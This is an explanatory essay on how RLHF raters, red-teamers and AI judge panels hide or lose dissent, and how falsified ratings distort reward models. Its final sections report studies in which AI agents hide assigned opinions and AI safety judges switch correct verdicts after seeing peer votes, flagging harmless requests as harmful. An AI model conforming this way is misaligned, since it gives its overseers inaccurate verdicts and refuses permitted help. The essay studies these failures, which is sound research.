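Interviews can reveal raters' motives that don't show in their ratings, but they need careful interpretation. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked raters which parts of their identity or experience bore on their judgements of fairness. One felt uncomfortable sharing personal details until she learned that the platform wouldn't pass them on, and some raters chose to withhold such details. Some raters' initial fairness scores differed from what they said on later reflection. The exercise led several people to reconsider, so some of them had probably changed their minds rather than revealed a view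 they had hidden.

### Whose judgement should a rating express?

A rating that differs from the rater's private view is distorted only if it was supposed to express that view. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they provide independent information about a fact or what a community believes. In the *authority* role, they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

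A rater may think an answer about household chemicals is dangerous but mark it "harmless" because the guideline requires that label for safety information about common products.

| Her role | What the rating should express | Effect of following the guideline against her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would decide | She does the job correctly |
| Evidence | What she knows or believes about the danger | The designers lose information they wanted |
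| Authority | What she would decide as a member of the public | The designers' choice replaces hers |

In the extension role, the rater hasn't falsified her preferences, because she was in effect asked what the developer's policy implies and she answered truthfully. OpenAI's researchers took this approach openly with InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". Checking raters' answers against the researchers' own makes sense for that purpose.

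When raters serve as evidence, the same check can defeat the purpose, because designers looking for a danger they have overlooked gain nothing from a rater who repeats the designers' own opinion. A guideline can still help by defining a term or correcting a factual mistake, but it distorts the ratings when it tells raters what to conclude. When raters serve as an authority, a company that removes them for disagreeing with it can no longer justify calling its raters representatives.

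Coyne argues that raters' roles should depend on the question. Designers can reasonably decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral, but they need evidence about the right dose of a medicine. For politically disputed behaviour, such as whether the model should take a stance or refuse, Coyne favours giving authority to the public. The roles can overlap. If the designers want the model to follow community standards, a rater who extends their judgement should report those standards rather than copy the designers' taste.

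Many instructions leave unclear whose standards raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean applying company policy, personal judgement or public opinion. If raters choose differently, the combined data will mix answers to several questions. Raters who share a private opinion could then give different ratings, and raters with opposite opinions could give the same one.

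Safety questions often ask raters about harm to other people. *Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that raters who judge "harm to others" usually don't learn who the others are. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found large differences between what raters considered harmful to themselves and what they considered harmful to other people. A rater who judges harm to others is giving a second-order belief. If most raters wrongly think that other people would find an answer harmless, they can all respond honestly and still put that mistake into the data.

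A company misdescribes who made the decision if it screens raters for agreement with its own staff and then presents their ratings as independent public judgement. Coyne warns that this can seem to shift responsibility from the designers to the raters.

### Raters with no settled view

A researcher has to check that raters have opinions before looking for hidden ones. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, people talked with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100.

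The researchers paired similar requests that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because many of the paired requests had received different answers, and a rater may well prefer one answer to another. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same request, answer and model.

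In one of those 44 cases, a person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They classified another 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. In four other cases the rater seemed to have misread the task, and the last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, these shares describe the kinds of inconsistency they found but not how common inconsistency is.

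Wording also affected ratings. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. In one in six comparisons, the same person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

To study consistency across many requests, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

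inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in an equally large random sample of the same rater's scores

A ratio of 0.25 means a rater's scores within the theme vary a quarter as much as their scores overall. A ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores tended to vary less within a theme than overall.

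On average, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent raters also flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the combined verdict more lenient, rather than cancelling out as random errors would.

The 13 points are the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the pool, although their summary describes them as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size, dropping one moves the pool's average by only about half as much. The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Verdicts changed for 17 requests when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half.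 The simulation didn't include randomly chosen halves for comparison, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have flipped if half the raters had been dropped at random.

A more basic objection is that the ratio can make raters look inconsistent when they have only noticed that requests differ. Suppose a theme contains five requests, ranging from mild to extreme. One rater scores them all at 90, for a variance of zero, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The ratio makes the first rater look more consistent, and that rater also has the higher average. Raters who score everything harshly could therefore produce some of the link between consistency and harsh scores, even if every rater had a settled view.

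The repeated "Hello" ratings don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that some ratings contain no opinion. Carelessness may explain some of them, though Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Job rules can also contribute to ratings without opinions. Android Authority described concerns among people who rate Google's Gemini models about a rule change affecting how they handled technical requests outside their expertise. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. A person can judge the format of a medical answer without knowing whether it is correct, but a rater who must also judge its accuracy may record a non-attitude.

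### Telling a hidden view from a missing one

Apparent conformity may also come from non-attitudes. A rater with no opinion may choose whatever the guideline seems to favour, and the recorded answer will look the same as one from a rater who hides their disagreement with the guideline.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a rater is sincere, because someone who falsifies a preference may do so very reliably. A rater who always gives the expected answer would score very well on a repeated-item test. A company that kept only its most consistent raters might remove people who are honestly uncertain and keep people who are insincere.

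Asking the same questions again in private would help. Suppose three raters each judge the same 20 answers twice for the client and twice in a survey that they trust the client will never see. These invented results show how the cases would differ:

| Rater | Answers changed between the client's two sessions | Answers changed between the two private sessions | Average marked "harmful": for the client / in private |
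|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 1 | 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Falsifying | 1 | 1 | 4 / 14 |
| No settled view | 9 | 10 | 10 / 9 |

A rater who falsifies their preferences gives the client consistent answers, and gives different but equally consistent answers in private. A rater with no settled view wavers in both settings. A rater who falls back on a rule such as "when unsure, mark it harmless" would give the client consistent answers but waver in private.

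The private questions would have to match the paid ones here too. If raters are paid to say what the client's policy implies and surveyed on what they personally think, their answers might differ only because the questions do.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, so that people don't remember their first answer. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Companies can't avoid the test by hiring more carefully, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency in their data.

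### Red-teamers

Red-teamers face different incentives from raters. Clients pay them to find faults, so they often welcome a report that the model failed. A red-teamer who privately considers a model's reply harmless may therefore gain by reporting it as a successful attack. But if the client seems to find a certain kind of fault trivial or embarrassing, a red-teamer who hopes for another contract may leave it out. Hidden disagreement could therefore make a model look either worse or better than the red-teamers think it is.

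A red-teamer, a second reviewer or an AI judge then has to decide whether a reported failure really is one, and studies of safety labels suggest that their verdicts would often differ. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), human annotators reviewed 152 model responses that an AI judge had already labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They disagreed with fewer than 2 per cent of the "safe" labels, but considered 11 per cent of the "unsafe" responses safe. The annotators were three of the paper's own authors, so they weren't neutral. The two outside experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* agreed in roughly 85 per cent of cases when separating unsafe behaviour from actions that were merely incomplete or aimed at the wrong target, a distinction red-teamers also have to make.

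Neither study examined working red-teamers, but they show that people can disagree about whether a model has behaved unsafely even when they have little reason to hide their opinions. A dispute between a tester and a reviewer therefore isn't in itself a sign of pressure.

In the phone study, a third expert settled disagreements, and the researchers calculated the agreement rate before that happened. A company that keeps only the final verdict loses the record of any dissent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses examples from AI annotators to distinguish three causes of disagreement: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous rules, and differences in values. An adjudicator can correct a mistake, and the company can clarify an ambiguous rule. But if the tester and reviewer have different values, the adjudicator's verdict only chooses between them. A tester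 who loses several such disputes may learn to report only what the reviewer will accept, which would raise the recorded agreement rate.

Unreported faults are harder to study than false ratings. Raters score every assigned item, so a researcher can compare those scores with their private answers, but a red-teamer who decides not to report a fault may leave no record to compare. Researchers could instead plant known faults in a model, tell some testers that earlier reviewers had considered such faults minor, and see whether those testers report fewer of them than the others do.

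Little or no published research seems to address how contracts affect what red-teamers report. Other data workers have faced unexplained dismissals, short contracts and limits on legal action, so researchers could check whether red-teamers face them too. Their experience is a weak guide to that of specialists who may have other clients and a professional reputation to protect. Outside organisations that test a company's models face related pressures.

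### What raters believe about other raters

No study appears to have asked RLHF raters or red-teamers what they think their colleagues privately believe, although a limited search could have missed one. Their answers would be needed to detect pluralistic ignorance in either group.

The closest study is *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023). It recruited about 750 Americans, split fairly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and Independents, to judge about 2,300 YouTube comments on political news. About 20 people rated each comment. They said how offensive they found it and how offensive they thought people with other political identities would find it. The researchers could then compare these predictions with those groups' own ratings.

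Many of the predictions were poor. Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well but misjudged Republicans, and Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about Republicans' reactions more than any other pair agreed about the third group, even though neither group predicted Republicans' reactions well. A company that asked Democrats and Independents to judge what offends Republicans would see high agreement and might mistake it for accuracy.

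That is a shared mistake about other people's opinions, which pluralistic ignorance also requires. But these raters predicted the views of other groups, and people generally misjudge outsiders more than members of their own group. The study also didn't test whether anyone changed an answer because of what they thought others believed.

Some of the error may have arisen because the groups had no clear opinion to predict. Pandita and colleagues reanalysed the same data and measured how much members of each group agreed about what offended them personally. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Republicans scored 0.14, Democrats 0.18 and Independents 0.21. Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting how other groups would react than when reporting their own reactions.

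An experiment could test whether beliefs about colleagues change ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on beliefs about the AI system. In the paper's example, a rater who expects a car to drive perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff, while one who expects mistakes will choose a longer, safer road. In the human study, changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities changed their stated preferences. These people weren't hiding their disagreement, because their new beliefs gave them a reason to judge differently.

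The same approach would work for raters' beliefs about each other, as it did with the men in Riyadh. Researchers could privately survey a pool about a set of answers, tell a random half of the raters how many colleagues thought each answer harmful, and then ask everyone to rate the answers for the client. If the informed raters moved towards the views they had given in private, mistaken beliefs about their colleagues had been keeping them from expressing those views. If they moved towards the reported majority whatever they had said in private, they were conforming to it.

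## What does a reward model learn from falsified ratings?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on a commercial pool, so the share of false ratings is unknown. The damage a given share would do is easier to work out, because developers turn ratings into rewards with a well-known formula.

### From ratings to rewards

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about cleaning a bathroom. Answer A warns that two of the products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and answer B leaves the warning out. The reward model has to give each answer a number. Developers most often fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

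P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater who sees both answers chooses A. r_A and r_B are the rewards for A and B, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The right-hand side is a logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if it is lower by 1, the probability is 27 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability the same.

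During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. With plenty of ratings for a pair, and nothing else constraining the model, the gap settles at

r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the share of ratings that favour A and ln is the natural logarithm. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41.

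### When falsification reverses the order

Let p be the share of raters who privately prefer A, and f the fraction of them who report B because they think everyone else prefers it. Assume that the raters who prefer B all say so. The observed share is then

q = p(1 − f)

and the learned order flips when q falls below one half, which happens when

f > 1 − 1/(2p)

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the ratings favour B once more than one in six of A's supporters report B. If a quarter of them do, only 45 of 100 ratings favour A, and the learned reward gap between A and B moves from +0.41 to −0.20. The reward model scores B, the answer without the warning, higher than A, although most raters think B is worse.

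The limit depends on how divided the raters are. If 55 per cent privately prefer A, the order flips when about 9 per cent of that group report preferring B. If 90 per cent prefer A, it takes about 44 per cent of the group. *Aligning to Illusions* reports a similar contrast in reward models trained on a public set of ratings with 30 per cent of the labels reversed. Reversing the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal mostly intact, but reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters may also be most willing to falsify their ratings on close calls, where false ratings do the most harm.

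The next stage of training magnifies the effect of falsified ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard version, in which the developer rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the language model originally gives A and B equally often and β is 10, it would choose A over B 98 per cent of the time with the honest gap of +0.41, but only 12 per cent of the time with the falsified gap of −0.20.

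A language model that already gave the warning 99 per cent of the time would still give it about 93 per cent of the time, so the damage is greatest when the original model gives the warning only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues developed this analysis to explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but it applies to any trait that the learned reward favours. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. A company could use the same approach to preserve warnings only if it already knew that its raters were hiding a preference for warnings.

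### Why more ratings don't help

Developers often collect several ratings per pair and keep the majority's choice. This tends to cancel out careless mistakes, but not one-sided falsification. The table shows the chance that the majority chooses A when 60 per cent of raters privately prefer it.

| Raters per pair | Everyone is honest | A random quarter of all raters click the wrong answer | A quarter of A's supporters report B |
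|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Random mistakes move votes in both directions: in every 100 raters, A loses 15 supporters but gains 10 of B's. A keeps a 55 to 45 majority, so a large enough pool will almost certainly choose it. When only A's supporters falsify their ratings, A loses the same 15 and gains none, which leaves it in the minority. The majority vote of three raters is then slightly less likely to be right than a single rating, and the majority vote of a thousand is almost certain to be wrong. If B's supporters falsified at the same rate as A's, the result would match random error, so the harm comes from only A's supporters falsifying.

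Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about raters under stress. If stress pushes judgements in no particular direction, averaging over many labels weakens its effect, but averaging doesn't remove a lasting shift in one direction, even when the raters work independently. When raters' errors are also correlated, each extra rating adds less information. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and don't claim that any deployed model has this fault. Still, the statistical point applies whether the pressure comes from distress or from a mistaken belief about colleagues.

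A routine accuracy check on ratings held back from training would miss the problem too, because those ratings come from the same raters under the same pressure. In the example, a reward model that wrongly ranks B first would match 55 per cent of the held-back ratings and so score higher than one with the correct order, which would match 45 per cent.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor indicator of wrong labels even when the errors are random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reversing a random 10 per cent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive. It halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong in a small model and 33 per cent in a larger one. With half the labels reversed, picking the best of up to 64 answers with the reward model worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the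 number of candidates grew. Statistical tests could detect the corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. A developer whose whole evaluator pool falsifies its ratings has no clean reference.

### What the ratings can't reveal

A company might hope to estimate f from the ratings and correct for it. But an observed share of 45 per cent fits many different pools:

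| Privately prefer A (p) | Fraction of these who report B (f) | Ratings that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 45% |
| 60% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 55% | 45% |

A million more ratings would let us estimate the last column very precisely but would not determine the other two. The falsification could even go in the opposite direction. If 30 per cent privately preferred A and about a fifth of B's supporters reported A, the share would again be 45 per cent. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more of the same data can't distinguish between the explanations.

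Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related result: anonymous ratings that force a choice between two answers reveal the average preference but not the individual preferences that produce it. An even split could mean that half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, that every rater wavers, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to pick.

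Two changes to the rating task separate these cases. Asking the same rater twice measures how much of the disagreement is lasting, because raters with firm views give the same answer both times, even when they disagree with one another. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both changes to separate the cases fully.

Neither change exposes consistent falsification, which their model doesn't include. If 60 per cent of a pool firmly preferred A but a quarter of those raters always reported B, the records would be the same as those from an honest pool in which 45 per cent firmly preferred A.

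Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, show that better statistics usually can't recover the truth from labels that are sometimes wrong. When the error rates are unknown and depend only on the true label, no method can in general learn the best rule for predicting that label. The one exception is when there are two possible labels and each is the true one for half the items.

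That exception doesn't cover pairwise ratings from raters who hide their preference for warnings. Shuffling the answers meets one of its conditions by putting the better answer on the left half the time. But the proof also requires the error rate to be the same for every pair with the same true label, and these raters make mistakes that depend on what the answers say, which shuffling doesn't change. Labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" might come closer to having fixed error rates, but the company would have to know that exactly half the answers are harmful.

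Research on careless workers offers a more hopeful result. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, describes the Dawid–Skene model, in which every item has one true label and each worker has their own error rate and makes mistakes independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the chance that the combined label is wrong falls exponentially as workers are added. If at least three workers label enough of the same items, researchers can also estimate each worker's error rate from the labels alone.

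This method could catch some falsification. If some answers are plainly dangerous and each rater independently hides that fact a quarter of the time, the pattern of agreement across many items would reveal it. But raters who share a wrong idea of what the client wants will falsify on the same items, and their agreement will be counted as reliability. And where people honestly prefer different answers, there is no single true label to recover.

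### How training loses the dissent that raters do report

Some raters do record their disagreement, but standard training often loses it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. Pressure to agree would also be hidden context, since the reward model receives only the request, the answers and the choice.

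Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so their ratings train the chatbot to leave the grant out. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but an answer that mentioned it would lose four comparisons out of five. Every user has answered honestly, but the ratings record only which answer people prefer, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

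They also prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. False ratings on one pair can therefore change how the model ranks other pairs. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of honest ratings, A beats C in 55 per cent, and C beats B in 55 per cent. If a third of the raters who prefer A to B start reporting B, and everyone stays honest about C, A's average win rate falls from 57.5 to 47.5 per cent and B's rises from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent. C's stays at 50 per cent, so the model's ranking changes from A, C, B to B, C, A.

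| Answer | Average win rate, all honest | Average win rate, with false ratings on A against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| B | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The whole order reverses. C now ranks above A, although 55 per cent of the ratings, all of them honest, prefer A to C.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie that is unrelated to social pressure. Someone who wants B to win can lower A's score by rating it below C, even if they prefer A to C. This is strategic voting rather than preference falsification, because the rater is trying to impose a view, not hide it. The recorded rating may look the same in both cases.

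Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This doesn't avoid the problem, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that Bradley–Terry reward models don't register splits among raters in practice, although in theory a pair of responses that divides raters evenly should get a gap between the two scores near zero. The study used the individual ratings behind two public datasets, with three to five raters per pair. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The second dataset's original release had left out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have had too few examples of divided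 raters. Most disagreements came from matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request, not from mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested whether the size of the reward gap distinguished pairs raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority's choice didn't improve this. One likely reason is that a reward model generalises from similar pairs instead of fitting each pair separately. If it has learned that raters tend to favour longer answers, it may score a long answer well above a short one even where raters disagreed.

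How developers combine ratings also affects the finished language model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who scored answers on five qualities, including toxicity. People who rated the same answer gave it different scores in about 85 per cent of cases. The researchers trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity scores, which they combined in five ways.

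| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The result for unanimous cases may be poor simply because requiring full agreement discards most of the data. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative. Both reduce each answer's ratings to one label, but a dissenter's extreme score shifts an average and not a majority vote. The choice between the two methods made about twice as much difference to toxicity as training on women's ratings instead of men's, which lowered it by 0.035.

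Finer scales also helped. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when Ali and colleagues collapsed the same ratings to two options. A finer scale might also limit the damage from falsification, since a nervous rater could shift a score by one point instead of reversing a two-way choice, though the study didn't test this. The lower toxicity shows that the discarded disagreement contained information useful for reducing toxicity, but it doesn't prove that the model represents its raters better.

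Making raters choose a single answer can also create an appearance of consensus by itself. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 requests on locally sensitive subjects. Each request went to three people, who saw three answers and could accept any number of them. For 79 per cent of the requests, at least two answers each had majority support. A majority accepted the third answer on the list for 73 requests, but it would have been the single winner for only 14.

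That 79 per cent is about what chance would produce, so it is weak evidence of several rival points of view. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If each person had accepted each answer independently at that rate, about 80 per cent of requests would have shown the same pattern. The written reasons are better evidence that some of the losing answers reflected a coherent local view. The researchers didn't train a reward model, and a Bradley–Terry model gives a score to every answer, not just the winner. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced-choice form can't record.

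### Modelling the whole distribution

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance, and a large variance suggests that people judge the answer very differently.

They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A standard reward model did so for 25 per cent of the prompts. Predicting a distribution alone raised the rate to between 30 and 32 per cent. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the rate, because this penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The better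 of the two versions then preferred the harmful answer for 13 per cent of prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues got a more modest improvement with similar models. On their measure of how well a model distinguishes pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, the best distributional models scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other. These models lost little or no accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. The scores are better than guessing, but a developer who used such a model to flag disputed answers would still miss many of them.

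How much a distributional model helps against falsification depends on how many dissenters still give their real opinion. In the bathroom example, 45 per cent of ratings favour the answer with the warning. A good distributional model would predict a nearly even split, and the company could send the pair for review even though the majority favoured the wrong answer. In a pool where 70 per cent think an answer harmful but only 10 per cent say so, the model would predict a small minority of objections, and a cautious scoring rule might still give them some weight. If all 70 per cent keep quiet, the model will correctly predict unanimous ratings, and no scoring rule can recover the missing objections.

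A company can recover the dissent that raters withheld only by using information from outside the ratings. If it knew f, the share of A's supporters who hid their preference, it could calculate A's true support p from the observed support q as p = q/(1 − f). In the example, 0.45/0.75 gives the original 60 per cent. The company would need a separate estimate of f for each kind of question, because raters may hide their views on politics but not on grammar. A bad estimate can do as much harm as making no correction. If the raters had been honest but the company assumed that 40 per cent of A's supporters were lying, it would turn true support of 45 per cent into a false majority of 75 per cent.

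## Do panels of AI judges hide dissent too?

AI models now make many of the judgements that developers once paid people to make. According to Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, developers use AI judges to rank models on leaderboards and to decide which are ready to deploy. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, write that an AI judge can also serve as a reward model during training.

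Any single model has blind spots, so some developers use a panel of models and take the majority verdict. The models may vote independently, or they may read one another's answers or debate before voting. A model can't lose a job for dissenting, so it isn't obvious that it would ever hide its disagreement.

### A simulated group of silent dissenters

In August 2026, YS, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether groups of AI agents show pluralistic ignorance, using 100 scenarios on topics such as work, campus life and politics. In one, a neighbourhood association considers phasing out petrol leaf blowers, and its president and several well-known residents have praised the plan.

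Each group had 20 agents. In their prompts, 16 had a private belief opposing the policy and the other 4 had a belief supporting it. The opponents' prompts also included an explanation of why everyone else seemed to be in favour, and an instruction to share their thoughts while fitting in.

Each agent first answered a private question about what it truly thought. Two rounds of discussion followed, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. The researcher then inserted a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. The discussion then ran for two more rounds.

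YS counted opponents as conforming if their public statements were supportive or neutral. A scenario counted as a cascade if public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | The same, without the two social instructions | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
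| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

Most opponents conformed in every model, and a single dissenter seldom changed that. GPT-4o was the exception, with cascades in almost half the scenarios.

YS also tried stronger messages on four of the models. When the dissenter mentioned speaking privately with several people who shared the concerns, GPT-4o's cascade rate rose to 64 per cent and Llama's to 47 per cent. When the dissenter instead announced an anonymous poll showing 80 per cent opposition, the true figure, GPT-4o's rate was only 25 per cent and Llama's 36 per cent. Kimi's rate stayed at zero with both messages. The men in Riyadh did respond to a true figure, but they heard it from the researchers, while the agents had only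 the dissenter's word for the poll.

After the discussion, agents running on three of the models estimated what percentage of members privately opposed the policy. The average guesses were 66 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 for GPT-4o and 42 for Kimi, all well below the true figure of 80.

Only GPT-4o's results clearly fit pluralistic ignorance, since 58 per cent of its agents thought fewer than half the group were opposed. Just 15 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's agents thought so. Most of the others conformed without believing they were in a minority, which is closer to preference falsification alone. Kimi's reported figures are inconsistent because the average guess could not have been 42 if only 0.1 per cent of its agents guessed below 50.

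### How much of this was role-play?

The agents opposed the policies because they were prompted to, so the private question mostly checked whether a model could repeat its instructions. An agent told to fit in may also conform simply because it is following instructions.

YS tested this by removing both the instruction to fit in and the description of the apparent consensus. Conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent, so those two lines don't fully explain it. But the rest of the prompt still contained pressure to conform. It described who backed the policy and, in the leaf-blower scenario, included a warning that opponents could look anti-environment. It also labelled the objection a "private belief", which a model might take as a cue not to voice it.

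A program scored the statements crudely, treating words such as "concerns" or "harmful" as signs of opposition and "reasonable" as a sign of support. It classed a statement with no such words as neutral and counted it as conformity, so an agent that only asked for more details about the cost could have counted as conforming. But when people labelled GPT-4o-mini's discussions in all 100 scenarios, they agreed with the program 82 per cent of the time and found more conformity than it did, 70 per cent against 58. The keywords therefore don't seem to have inflated the result, at least for that model.

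The study is good evidence that a model assigned to play someone with an unpopular opinion will often hide that opinion. An AI judge reaches its own verdict instead of being assigned one, often on a question with a right answer, so we would need a separate test to learn whether it would abandon that verdict under pressure.

### When judges see other votes

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open-weight models whether items from six safety datasets were harmful. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message from six simulated peers who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

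| What the judges had seen | Harmless items flagged by the average judge | Harmless items flagged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the item harmful | 87.5% | 100% |

One harmless item was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when judging alone and harmful after reading the peers' message. As with one-sided falsification among raters, majority voting made the errors worse, because the message pushed nearly all the judges the same way.

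The models followed 75 per cent of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 17 per cent of those towards "safe". The panel therefore became far too cautious, while the share of harmful items it missed barely changed.

Six identical wrong votes are an extreme case, and a single wrong vote had a much smaller effect. Susceptibility also varied between models. In a smaller test on OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong label on 78 to 95 per cent of harmless items, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini switched on 8 to 20 per cent, and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini on 12 to 58 per cent.

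*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that five of six models conformed more when the prompt mentioned that the votes would feed into a performance evaluation. This information has no bearing on which option is correct, so the conformity can't come only from judges sensibly treating other votes as evidence about the right answer.

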